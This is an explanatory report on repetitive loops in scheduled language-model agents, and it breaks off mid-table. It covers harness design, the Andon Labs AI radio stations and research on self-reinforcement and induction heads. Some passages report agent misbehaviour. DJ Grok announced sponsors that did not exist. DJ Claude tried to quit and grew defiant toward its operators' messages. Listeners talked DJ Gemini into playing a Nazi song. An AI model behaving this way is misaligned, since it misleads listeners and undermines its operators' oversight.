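# Repetitive loops in language-model agents that run on open-ended schedules

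## How an agent runs on a schedule, and when repetition is a fault

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web search or a command line, and acts on the results. Many agents work for a person who reads each answer and then asks for something else. Others run with nobody in the conversation. A timer starts them every few minutes or every morning, and they may go on for days or months. Some of these agents have kept repeating one message or action long after it stopped being relevant to events around them. The best-known case is an AI radio host that repeated the same weather line roughly every three minutes for weeks.

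This is called a degenerate loop. Much repetition is harmless, though, and some is what the agent's owner wants. For example, a monitor that reports "all clear" every half hour may be working perfectly. To tell a degenerate loop from harmless repetition, one has to know what the model receives each time it runs and what is missing when no person takes part.

### The agent cycle

The harness is the software around the model. It calls the model, runs the tools and determines what text the model gets. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow the same outline.

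The harness begins by building the context, which is all the text the model gets for one call. For Codex, this includes general instructions, a list of available tools, the agent's permissions, the working directory and, at the end, the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a tool call. Suppose the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model first calls a tool to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the tool call and the printed file to the end of the context, and calls the model again. This cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model writes a message instead of a tool call, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

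The model retains nothing from one call to the next. Codex sends the whole record with every request, so each context begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The part of the context that records the agent's earlier messages, tool calls and results is the history. The agent's own output therefore becomes part of its later input, and a sentence it wrote an hour ago is text in the context just as a new tool result is. Outdated information also stays in the context. When the working directory changes mid-conversation, Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old one in place, because changing earlier text would force the system to redo computation it could otherwise reuse.

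### Context window, compression and reset

A history that only grows will eventually exceed the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call, including both input and output. When the count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the accumulated items with a shorter list that represents the conversation so far. Bolin calls this compaction; this report uses the general term compression. In an early version, the user had to trigger it manually, and the model wrote a summary that replaced the history. Codex now does it automatically. Either way, the agent continues from a shortened history, which may keep a conclusion but omit the tool result that supported it.

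A reset starts the agent again with a fresh context, and only what the agent saved elsewhere survives. How much survives depends on the harness. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to chat channels, files, tools and a scheduler, keeps the agent's memory in plain text files. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock while twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. On every turn, the harness inserted files containing operating instructions, a persona, notes on the user and, in private sessions, long-term memories into the context. Shortly before compression, it also gave the agent a silent extra turn to write down anything worth keeping.

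The agents could edit all of these files, including their own instructions. A reset clears the history but not the files, so a mistake that an agent has saved in them can reappear in the next context. An agent may also fail to save something it later needs. Shapira and colleagues found memory across sessions fairly unreliable in practice.

### Heartbeats and cron jobs

A scheduled task is a task the harness starts at fixed times or intervals, without a human prompting each run. OpenClaw had two ways to schedule tasks at the time of the study.

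The heartbeat is a periodic check-in. The harness gives the agent a turn in its main session, which holds its ongoing conversation, every 30 minutes by default or every hour for some account types. The prompt contains instructions to follow a short checklist in a file and raise whatever needs attention. The agent may then answer an email, run a script or write to its owner. If nothing needs attention, it replies HEARTBEAT_OK, which the harness does not pass on to the owner.

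A cron job, named after the Unix scheduling program, runs at a set time, for example to send a briefing at seven every morning. It can run in a session separate from the main conversation and deliver its result to a chosen channel.

The two differ most in what history the model gets. A heartbeat every 30 minutes puts 48 nearly identical prompts a day into one session. According to OpenClaw's older heartbeat documentation, the chat display hides these prompts and the bare HEARTBEAT_OK replies, but the underlying transcript can still contain them. An owner may therefore see an empty chat while these exchanges accumulate in the transcript. How much of this history reaches the model has varied by version. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes, for example, list a fix that removes silent heartbeat reasoning turns from later context.

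Running each heartbeat in a fresh, isolated session avoids the accumulation. The older documentation recommends this mainly to save money, since it cuts the input from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000 per run. An isolated run has no earlier messages to copy, but it also has no record that the agent said the same thing half an hour ago, unless the agent wrote that down in a file. As intermediate options, OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes a named session that keeps its context across runs and a detached run that reads only the last part of a conversation.

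OpenClaw has since turned the heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, new installations get a "Proactive check" that still runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation by default, and the agent answers NO_REPLY to stay silent. The same change removed a filter that had held back duplicate heartbeat messages, so repeated updates can now reach the user. This arguably helps the study of loops, because the filter hid repetition from the user without addressing its cause.

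### What a human turn supplies

In Bolin's example, the agent reports that it has added the diagram, and the user replies that the diagram is not bad but the bike shed is missing. This reply shows the agent what the user wants and that its last output fell short. If the user had been satisfied, the work would have stopped there, because Codex waits for the next message.

An agent on a schedule receives its next prompt regardless of what it wrote, and the prompt is usually the same as before. The agent can still get new information through tools, but it has to look for that information and use it. Nobody objects to a stale message, so it stays in the history uncorrected. The run also needs a stop condition, a rule that ends it when it reaches a goal, a limit or a date, but people and agents can both create jobs without one.

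OpenClaw tries to make up for part of this with instructions, which help only as far as the model follows them. In isolated runs, OpenClaw tells the agent that no one is present to clarify or approve, and that its final reply must be the finished result, not a plan or a question. The agent is told to return NO_REPLY when nothing needs doing, and in trusted jobs it may delete a job that has served its purpose. The older heartbeat prompt included the line "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats."

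The harness has firmer limits of its own, but they guard against other problems. By default, OpenClaw stops an isolated agent run after 60 minutes, but later scheduled runs continue. Since v2026.8.1, it also switches off a recurring job after ten consecutive execution failures, and one successful run resets the count to zero. A run that finishes normally counts as a success even if it delivers the same stale sentence as the previous run.

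Session expiry is a more useful safeguard, though an accidental one. If a session is set to expire after a period without use, OpenClaw measures that period from the last real message and ignores the agent's scheduled turns. So an agent that nobody talks to can get a fresh context even though it keeps running on schedule.

*Agents of Chaos* explains these scheduling mechanisms well, but it is weak evidence about what happens when agents run unattended for months. People started most of the agents' actions. Scheduled tasks frequently failed to run, and an upgrade during the study only partly fixed the problem. The agents could have used heartbeats to work through their own plans, but they rarely did. They asked their owners for instructions instead, in one case after the owner had told the agent to act autonomously.

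### Proper repetition and degenerate loops

A degenerate loop is a run of repeated messages or actions in which the agent no longer responds to new information. The repeated text alone is not enough to identify one. For example, an agent that gives hourly weather reports could say "56 degrees" six times in a row on two different days, but be responding to new readings on only one of them.

| Hour | Reading on a steady day | Reading on a warming day | Message on both days |
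|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 50 | "56 degrees" |
| 2 | 56 | 53 | "56 degrees" |
| 3 | 56 | 56 | "56 degrees" |
| 4 | 56 | 59 | "56 degrees" |
| 5 | 56 | 62 | "56 degrees" |
| 6 | 56 | 64 | "56 degrees" |

On the steady day every report is correct, so a listener can tune in at any hour and get what they need. On the warming day five of the six reports are wrong, and the third is right by coincidence. A program that compares only the messages gets six identical strings on each day, so it would have to raise an alarm on both days or on neither. A person who checked only the third hour of the warming day would find no error.

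Six correct reports of "56 degrees" on a steady day do not establish that the agent was reading the thermometer, because an agent stuck on that message would have produced the same log. A tester can find out in one run by feeding the agent a false reading of 70 and checking whether the message changes.

On the warming day, the repeated reports of 56 could have several causes. The agent may never have called the weather tool, or it may have called the tool, received 62 and written 56 anyway. The tool may also have returned an old stored value of 56 every hour, in which case the agent reported its input correctly and the tool needs fixing. Anyone who has the recorded calls and results can tell these cases apart. Repetition can be a fault even when the wording changes. "Holding at 56" followed by "still a mild 56 out there" is the same fault if the temperature has reached 64.

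The same test applies to quiet replies. Nous Research's agent framework, Hermes, also has a heartbeat. *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a prompt that tells the agent to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed, so that an idle check does not generate busywork. In its example, an agent checks a set of automated software tests every 15 minutes, finds 14 of 37 complete, and answers that it has nothing to report yet. The agent could properly give that answer several times. A hundred HEARTBEAT_OK replies in a row are also proper if the inbox held nothing urgent, but they are a serious failure if it held an urgent message.

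A script, rather than the model, can check whether anything has changed. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes condition watchers, small scripts that run on the timer, compare the current state with the last one and call the model only if the two differ. With a watcher on the thermometer, the day of steady temperature would produce only one report. This suits an alert better than a radio bulletin, because radio listeners tune in at different times and need the temperature even if it hasn't changed. The script's check can also fail, and OpenClaw warns that a watcher that goes quiet when this happens "looks healthy while broken".

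### Words, messages and actions

A model can repeat itself within a single output, writing the same phrase again and again. The harness adds tool results only between calls, so the model gets no new outside information until the output ends. The repetition stops only if the model breaks out of it on its own or the output reaches a length limit.

Repetition of whole messages across outputs is harder to spot because each message may read well on its own. The radio host's weather line was an example. New information could have arrived between outputs, so it matters whether the agent fetched it and whether it changed the text.

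An agent can also repeat actions. A looping action is a tool call that an agent repeats with the same arguments and that returns the same result. Whether it is a fault depends on what could have changed between calls. If the agent with the software tests checks again after 15 minutes and still finds 14 of 37 complete, a second or third check is reasonable. After fifty checks with the same result, the tests have probably hung, and the agent should report that. Printing the same file twice in a row is a fault if nothing could have changed the file in between.

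An agent can also repeat its actions without repeating its messages, or the reverse. A filter for duplicate text will miss an agent that makes the same failing call but describes each attempt in new words, and a count of repeated actions will miss one that repeats a sentence without calling any tools. Repeated actions can do more direct harm, because a tool call may have effects outside the conversation, such as sending a second identical email when the first was enough.

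## Four AI-run radio stations and the repeated weather report

DJ Grok, the radio host that repeated the weather report, was one of four AI presenters that began broadcasting on the internet in December 2025. Andon Labs, the company behind them, gives AI agents real businesses to run and publishes what happens. Its agents had already run a store, a café and vending machines, as well as a simulated vending business. Most of what outsiders know about the repeated weather report comes from Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened*, published on 13 May 2026.

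### The setup

Each station used a different company's model. Anthropic's Claude ran Thinking Frequencies, OpenAI's GPT ran OpenAIR, Google's Gemini ran Backlink Broadcast, and xAI's Grok ran Grok and Roll Radio. The agents started with $20 each, enough for a few songs, and had tools to buy music, build a schedule, keep the queue full, read and answer posts on X, search the web, check their audience figures and manage their money.

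All four agents got the same starting prompt, which included the instruction "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit" and the sentence "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever." The job was therefore an unbounded task, one with no defined end. The agents also had no stop condition, and the prompt gave them no reason to expect one.

For the first months, a simple harness had each agent pick a song, queue it, write some commentary, check X and begin again. Each round led straight into the next, whereas OpenClaw's heartbeat waits for a timer. Little changed between rounds except the song and the time. Posts on X could have brought in new material, but according to Shimabukuro (2026), the agents had almost no listeners during these months, so most new material had to come from each agent's own web searches.

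Andon replaced the models several times while the stations kept running. These are the changes that have dates:

| Date | Station | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Gemini | The station starts with Gemini 3 Pro |
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash takes over |
| 11 March 2026 | Grok | Andon changes the model |
| April 2026 | Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 takes over |
| 28 to 30 April 2026 | Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash stops, and Gemini 3.1 Pro starts two days later |
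| 2 May 2026 | Grok | Grok 4.3 takes over |
| By 13 May 2026 | All four | Andon moves the stations to a new harness |
| 14 May 2026 | All four | Andon launches the stations publicly |

Four of these eight entries fall within about two weeks at the end, which makes it hard to say which change caused what.

### DJ Grok's 56 degrees

Early on, Grok could not keep its internal reasoning separate from what it broadcast, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. Scraps of LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, appeared in its scripts. One was \boxed{}, a command that frames text, which models commonly use to mark the final answer to a maths problem. Andon Labs counted a rise in its use from 9 to 186 times a day. One entire segment consisted of the word "post".

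In Andon's account, DJ Grok reported "weather is fifty six degrees with clear skies" about every three minutes after the model change of 11 March. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson announced Andon's report on Hacker News, writing as lukaspetersson in *We let AIs run radio stations*, and a reader there picked out one of the broadcasts containing the weather line. The agent opens that broadcast with what sounds like a record of office work, saying it has added notes to a "u f o comedy hour" in the schedule and reading out the block's ID number. It then gives the time ("three o twenty one in the afternoon"), invites listeners to call in, mentions that ambient music is playing, gives the weather and says "the end".

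DJ Grok then joked about the internet domain aliens.gov, which had been in the news, saying that the domain is registered but "the site is ghosting us like a u f o". The agent turned the joke into a sign-off and kept using it. By mid-April, Andon found the same phrases in every one of the station's almost 500 daily broadcasts.

The weather line was a fault by the test in the previous section, because no city has 56 degrees and clear skies at every hour for weeks. Only the station's tool records could show the cause. The broadcasts differed from one another. The time of day presumably changed each time, and the ID number would have changed whenever the agent edited a different block. A filter for exact duplicates could therefore have missed all of them.

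One report every three minutes comes to 480 a day, practically the station's whole output, so "every three minutes" and "in every broadcast" describe the same thing. But if the repeated phrases reached every broadcast only by mid-April, the three-minute rate probably describes the last weeks of the run better than its beginning.

Andon says the run lasted 84 days, but its own dates do not fit that figure. The model changed on 11 March, and Grok 4.3 started on 2 May, only 52 days later. Even if the line had continued under Grok 4.3 until the day the report came out, the total would be 63 days. The Decoder and the Swiss news site Watson's article *«Unerträglich»* ("unbearable") both repeat the 84-day figure without comment, but they took it from Andon and so do not independently confirm it.

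Perhaps the line began earlier than the order of the account suggests. Eighty-four days before 2 May is 7 February, when the previous model was still running the station. Or Andon may have mistakenly repeated the number from its account of Gemini's station, where it also gives 84 days for a fixed template. The dates fit there, because Gemini 3 Flash stopped on 28 April, 84 days after 3 February, and Andon says the template was in place by February. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, though.

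The start date affects what could have caused the repetition. If DJ Grok was already announcing 56 degrees on 7 February, the line continued after the model was replaced on 11 March, so a quirk of one model can't fully explain it. If the line began after 11 March, this reasoning doesn't apply. Either way, the repetition lasted for weeks. At 480 reports a day, there would have been about 25,000 reports in 52 days or about 40,000 in 84 days.

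### Gemini's template

Andon dates the stages of Gemini's decline more precisely. In its first week, running on Gemini 3 Pro, DJ Gemini was arguably the best of the four. It introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with the story of George Harrison writing the song in Eric Clapton's garden while skipping a meeting. (The Decoder credits this good start to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model arrived only on 30 April.)

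After 96 hours the agent was already short of material and began pairing mass tragedies from history with cruelly apt songs. It followed the Bhola cyclone of 1970, which killed an estimated 500,000 people in East Pakistan, with Pitbull and Kesha's "Timber", which has a line about going down. The agent's recorded reasoning shows that it chose the pairing on purpose. The formula was tasteless, but each use needed a different disaster and a matching song, so the content kept changing.

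On 17 December Andon switched the station to Gemini 3 Flash, and the agent began using corporate jargon. Andon lists phrases such as "visceral anchors" and "structural recalibration", which sound assertive but mean nothing. On 6 January the agent first used the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest." It was saying this 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January, or about once every six minutes.

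By February the agent's commentaries followed one template, which Andon found in about 99% of sessions over 84 days. The agent rotated through eight show names according to the time of day, among them "The System Pulse" at 4 a.m. and "The Pulse Grid" at 6 p.m. The paragraphs had the same structure and jargon and ended with the same sign-off. The broadcasts changed over the course of a day, but the changes followed the clock and repeated the next day.

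During this time the agent still searched the web, but for its own jargon. Its queries used the same phrases as its broadcasts, so they were unlikely to turn up anything that would have changed the subject. Anyone monitoring the station by counting tool calls would have seen an agent that regularly looked things up. DJ Gemini named one real-world entity in about 4,461 broadcasts.

DJ Gemini did mention some new events on air, but in distorted form. Watson reports that it described failed attempts to buy music as a "digital blockade" by corporations and called its listeners "biological processors". Because it described the failed purchases in the vocabulary it already used, a listener would have had trouble working out that the station couldn't buy a song. The term "degenerate loop" fits DJ Grok's weather line well but DJ Gemini a little less well, because DJ Gemini sometimes responded to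 events, although its responses didn't change the pattern.

### GPT and Claude

GPT also had no audience and ran on the same prompt and the same kind of harness, but it did not end up repeating itself in this way. DJ GPT wrote slow prose that Andon thought read more like short stories than radio. Its vocabulary diversity was 35%, well above that of the other stations. The Decoder explains this figure as a type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it is a fair comparison only between samples of similar length. The gap between GPT and the other stations does agree with Andon's other observations.

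DJ GPT talked about the music, including who had produced a record and when it came out. Each round of the cycle includes a song, which gave the agent new facts to mention that did not depend on listeners or events. Following the news does not seem to explain why DJ GPT stayed varied, since it mentioned an average of 1.3 real political entities a day and never more than 11, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. The other three agents also had songs to talk about, but DJ Grok and DJ Gemini made far less use of them once they had settled into repeated phrases.

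DJ Claude, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, moved from one preoccupation to another, including labour unions, strikes, work-life balance and spirituality. After an immigration officer shot and killed someone in Minneapolis, the agent named the victim on air, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. One broadcast described tear gas in the city's streets and then introduced Katy Perry's "Roar". Andon thinks the agent's fixation on the shooting was probably arbitrary, and that it would have reacted the same way to another story in a different week.

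DJ Claude's interest in working conditions extended to its own, and it tried to quit. In a long broadcast on 4 March, it described the system as "designed to keep me performing" and directed listeners to immigrant-support organisations. Andon tried to keep the station going with automated messages of encouragement, but DJ Claude treated them as orders from an authority and grew more defiant.

Most of this was not a degenerate loop, because the agent took in news reports, bought songs that suited them and reacted to messages, even if it always came back to the same few concerns. Its themes may still have reinforced themselves more slowly, since a station that has spent its last money on protest songs has mainly protest songs to introduce. In May, about a month after Opus 4.7 took over, a listener on Hacker News still heard a lot of union protest music with commentary on DJ Claude's station.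 The new model had inherited the record collection, but it may also have had the same leanings, or listeners may have steered it toward those themes, which this listener found easy to do.

### What happened when the models changed

lukaspetersson described the project on Hacker News as an evaluation of which model is best at running a radio station. Andon did not set up the stations to study repetition, but it swapped models on stations that kept running, which created something close to natural experiments. Comparing a station before and after a swap gives evidence about whether a phrase persists because the model favours it or because the history is full of it.

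Gemini 3 Flash ran for 20 days before it first produced "Stay in the manifest", and eight days after that it was using the phrase 229 times a day. A model's weights do not change while it is in use, so a fixed preference for the phrase should have shown up at a roughly steady rate from the start. Something in the text the model received had probably changed. On Grok's station, \boxed{} rose similarly, from 9 to 186 uses a day. Both increases would follow from self-reinforcement, the tendency of text to become more probable the more often it already appears in the context, which the next section covers.

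Phrases can also accumulate outside the history. DJ Gemini's eight show names recurred at the same hours every day, which suggests that they were in the programming schedule the agent wrote for itself. Grok's UFO comedy hour was a schedule block with notes attached. Clearing the history would leave such entries in place, much as resetting an OpenClaw agent leaves its files.

The evidence from the model changes is mixed. Grok 4.20 GA ("general availability", a full release after testing) took over the station's existing history and kept using the same phrases, as expected if the history was sustaining them. But releases in one model family have a lot in common, so the new model might have used those phrases even without the history.

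Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, began to leave the template within about a day, after Gemini 3 Flash had followed it for 84 days. The pattern had held in 99% of sessions over those twelve weeks, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The change of model, or something Andon did along with it, very probably caused the shift. Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently moved away from the template even though some of the old material was still in its context or its schedule, since a model that had never seen the template would have had no reason to start out with it.

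With Grok 4.3, the agent stopped repeating the weather line and rarely spoke at all. Only about 3% of the 5,404 messages it generated, roughly 160, contained any speech. If the count covers the eleven days from 2 May to the report, the agent produced nearly 500 messages a day, about the old rate, and spoke about 15 times a day. Andon thought its speech sounded more human than before. This is weak evidence that the agent escaped repetition, though, because an agent that rarely speaks has few chances to repeat itself on air.

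The changes are consistent with the history supplying the phrases and the model determining how readily it continues them. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 GA continued them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only briefly. Neither cause seems sufficient alone, since Gemini 3.1 Pro left the template despite the history, and Gemini 3 Flash took weeks to reach it, which would be hard to explain if only the model mattered.

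It is also unclear how much history a new model inherited. The UFO broadcast quoted on Hacker News runs to almost 80 words. At 480 such broadcasts a day, Grok's speech would come to about 37,000 words a day and nearly two million over 52 days, not counting tool calls and results. That is more than a context window is likely to hold, so the harness must have dropped or compressed older material. A summary of the station's style would pass on a template differently from a list of the last 200 broadcasts that all end the same way.

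The larger difficulty is that each station was run only once. A reader on Hacker News objected that each station is a single path a model happened to take, and that the themes could have come from a random walk. This is a fair objection to any claim that Grok repeats itself and GPT does not. In a second run, GPT might have settled on a catchphrase in January, and Gemini might never have come up with "Stay in the manifest". Another reader suggested running two separate Claudes to see whether they developed alike. Petersson himself told Business Insider, as Watson reports, that the experiment alone does not support general conclusions about what the models can do.

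The objection applies less to the changes within a station. Chance may have determined which phrase DJ Gemini adopted, but it does not easily explain why one phrase then filled nearly all of its output, or why that ended just after a model change. However, there was no control for these changes. On 28 April Andon could have copied the Gemini station's history and schedule and given them to several fresh runs of Gemini 3 Flash and several of Gemini 3.1 Pro, with further runs of each model starting from nothing. If only the Flash runs with the old history had gone back to the template, the cause would have been the combination of that model and that history. If the Flash runs that started from nothing had also reached similar jargon after a few weeks, the model's own tendencies would explain more of the repetition.

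### After the move to a new harness

By the time the report came out, Andon had moved all four stations to the harness it uses for its store, café and vending machines. Instead of following a fixed round of song, commentary and X, the agents could now spend time in a "back office", send emails and manage longer tasks. Andon made the change because the stations' business results were weak. Only DJ Gemini had closed a sponsorship deal, $45 for a month of advertising, and the sponsors that DJ Grok boasted about on air did not exist. Andon thinks the old harness contributed to these results. It does not say the harness contributed to the repetition, and the weeks after the move give little reason to think it did.

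In the days after the report appeared, listeners on Hacker News noticed that Grok and Roll Radio was stuck. The agent kept repeating "Queues clear, let's dive into All Blues by Miles Davis", and another listener heard it still doing so five hours after the first comment. The voice and inflection differed slightly each time, so the speech system was probably generating new audio for each repetition rather than replaying one file. Listeners could not tell whether the agent was writing a new message each time or had written the sentence hundreds of times in a single output.

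One commenter guessed that the context had overflowed and the starting prompt had dropped out of it. Petersson replied that the station was broken because Grok 4.3 was not doing so well. Neither provided logs. The episode still shows that Grok could get stuck under the new harness too, so repetition did not require the old cycle of song, commentary and X.

Listeners also noticed repeated songs. According to a comment on Hacker News, Grok and Roll Radio's statistics page showed that the station had played Darude's "Sandstorm" 228 times in 14 days, or about 16 times a day. In an undated comment on SWLing Post (2026), a site for radio hobbyists, a reader complained that the station had been playing the same two-minute version of the Beatles' "Yesterday" for hours. These reports are anecdotal, and repeated songs are weaker evidence than repeated speech because all the stations had small libraries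 and little money to enlarge them. However, a small library does not easily explain playing one song for hours.

DJ Gemini, now on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had stopped using its old template, but a listener who enjoyed the station for a few hours noticed that it now mentioned the tip jar in almost every break. Petersson replied that this annoyed Andon too, and that the company had tried to make the agent act like a chief executive rather than a beggar. The mentions at least had a purpose, since the agent was supposed to make money.

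The public launch also changed the agents' situation, because thousands of people now listened, wrote in and paid. A Hacker News commenter heard the agent on Grok's station thank a donor who had asked for more variety. The agent then chose a piece by Bill Evans, who had played piano on "All Blues". So the agent that got stuck on one sentence could also act on an outside suggestion and make a sensible connection. The comments do not show whether the donation ended the loop or arrived at some other time.

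The fullest account of the period after May is Shimabukuro's article, which was written with ChatGPT's help and summarises a follow-up Andon published on 7 July. By then the stations had earned about $5,700 in total. Claude's station had the largest audience, with about 11,200 listening hours, and Grok's had the smallest, with 2,400. The agents could now write software, buy advertising and email people, but they mostly settled into a simpler routine of buying songs, talking and reacting to listeners, which is close to what the old harness had made them do.

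Listeners gave the DJs new information, but the DJs repeated some of that too. DJ Grok treated a listener who paid it one dollar as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Other listeners persuaded DJ Gemini to switch languages and, once, to play a Nazi marching song, for which it apologised. A DJ that reacts to its audience is less likely to keep giving the same temperature for weeks, but listeners' requests may conflict with the station's goals.

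Shimabukuro also reports that Grok kept falling into low-quality loops and became so bad that Andon paused the station, though he gives no date for the pause. Grok's trouble thus continued after the stations had a new harness and listeners. The other stations repeated themselves less, but it is impossible to tell from the July figures whether this was because of the new harness, the newer models or the listeners, since all of these arrived within a few weeks.

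## Why text already in the context gets repeated

The best-studied explanation for why a phrase like DJ Gemini's catchphrase becomes more frequent is self-reinforcement, in which each copy of a sentence in the context makes the next copy more likely. Researchers have measured this since 2019, but mostly in small models and within single outputs, so applying their results to an agent that writes thousands of separate messages requires some care.

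### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the context to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called decoding picks one. That token then becomes part of the context for the next calculation.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. The temperature setting, T, changes the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31. The closer the temperature gets to zero, the more sampling resembles greedy decoding.

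In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed how much the decoding method affects repetition. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|
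| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search (tracks the 16 most probable continuations) | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Sampling from all tokens, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Top-p sampling, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Human writers | 0.28% |
| Sampling from all tokens, temperature 1 | 0.22% |

When Holtzman and colleagues gave a language model the opening of a news story about unicorns, beam search soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from all tokens avoided the loop but produced nonsense, because the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together make up a sizeable share of the draws. As a compromise, they proposed top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95.

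Holtzman and colleagues found that the model gave the loops produced by greedy decoding and beam search a higher probability than human writing, so these methods weren't missing better text that the model rated higher. They suggest that human text seldom stays predictable for long because people avoid stating the obvious, so a procedure that always looks for the most predictable text will produce text no human would write. They also found that the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated, even if the phrase was a random string.

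### Measuring self-reinforcement

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this experimentally in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

The researchers put up to 100 copies of a sentence in the context and measured the probability of each token in the next copy. With "I love oranges", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". Because they supplied the copies themselves, they could vary the number of repetitions while keeping the sentence the same. The effects of the repetition and of the sentence itself would have been harder to separate in loops that arose naturally.

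They measured the average probability of the sentence's tokens, the share of tokens that had become more probable than in the original sentence, and the "winner rate", which is the share of tokens that had both gained probability and become the model's top choice. A token that rises from 0.01 to 0.05 has gained probability, but greedy decoding still won't pick it, so the winner rate is the best of the three measures of whether the model would repeat the sentence.

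The test used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After a single copy, more than 90% of tokens in each group had become more probable. All three measures kept rising with more copies, then levelled off. They rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. A model's own output tends to consist of probable sentences, so it is especially prone to this effect. A stock line about clear skies is presumably more prone to it than an odd one.

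Xu and colleagues then trained the model to make a sentence less likely each time it repeats. Their method, DITTO, fills the model's input with copies of one sentence and penalises the model unless each token's probability is a fixed fraction of what it was in the previous copy. If the fraction is one half, a token's probability should fall from 0.8 to 0.4, then to 0.2. Half of the training updates used ordinary text, so that the model would still copy names and set phrases when it should.

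With greedy decoding, DITTO cut the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.85%, compared with 0.01% in human text. The model also got slightly better at predicting ordinary text, and crowdworkers preferred its passages to the original model's in 84% of comparisons. A rival method, unlikelihood training, cut duplicate sentences to 0.05%, but the model's output often had little to do with the prompt. More importantly for explaining loops, a sentence's probability still rose with each copy under unlikelihood training, whereas it fell under DITTO.

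Training can therefore reverse self-reinforcement, at least in a model of this size. That is of limited use to someone running an agent on a commercial model they cannot retrain. Xu and colleagues also needed a stronger penalty for open-ended writing than for summarising news articles, and they suspect that repetition is worse when the task leaves more freedom. If so, a radio-host agent with no end date and no listeners would be especially prone to repetition, because its task has so few constraints.

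### Induction heads

Xu and colleagues did not identify which part of the network does the copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) probably provides part of the answer. Modern language models are transformers, networks whose attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern the way it continued earlier in the text.

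Suppose the context contains "fifty six degrees" and the model has just written "fifty" again. In an earlier layer, another head has added to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "six" includes a record of "fifty". The induction head attends to positions that follow a "fifty", in this case the position of "six", and raises the probability of "six" as the next token. Once the model has written "six", the same process raises the probability of "degrees", and so on through the sentence. In general, if A was followed by B earlier, the head makes B more probable after the next A.

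This does not depend on what the tokens mean. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on random sequences, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that random strings also become more probable when repeated.

More copies of a sentence could have a stronger effect because each copy adds a matching position, and together the matches receive a larger share of an attention head's total, which is always 1 across earlier positions. As a rough illustration, suppose each matching position gets 100 times as much attention as any other, and there are 1,000 other positions. One match then receives 9% of the attention, ten matches receive 50% in total, and a hundred receive 91%. Real heads are more complicated, but they also divide a fixed total.

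Removing induction heads would do a lot of damage, because a model needs the same copying to spell an unfamiliar name correctly or follow the format of an example. Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads may account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. They studied 34 models and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Their evidence is strong and causal for small models built only from attention layers, but mostly correlational for large ones. They also propose that some heads match patterns that are similar but not identical, which might help explain how a template persists while its words change.

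Induction heads probably explain only part of this repetition. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work that found a small set of "repetition neurons" and substantially reduced repetitive text by switching them off. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) concludes that the loops a model falls into after natural text depend on different mechanisms from the repetition an experimenter induces by putting copies in the context. This difference limits what the experiment with the oranges can show about how loops begin.

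Other researchers look for the cause in the training data. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and repetition in the output. When they made the model ignore some of the repeated words during training, it produced far fewer loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts this account with the one based on copying circuits, but also cites evidence that the amount of repetition in the training data affects whether induction heads form. Both accounts may therefore be right, with the training data leading a model to form the circuits it then uses to repeat a particular sentence.

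### The arithmetic of a long run

Suppose an agent repeats its last message with a fixed probability p and otherwise writes something new. A run of exactly n messages takes n − 1 repeats and then a change, so its probability is p^(n−1) × (1 − p). The average run, counting its first message, is 1/(1 − p) messages long.

| p | Average run | Chance that a run reaches 100 messages |
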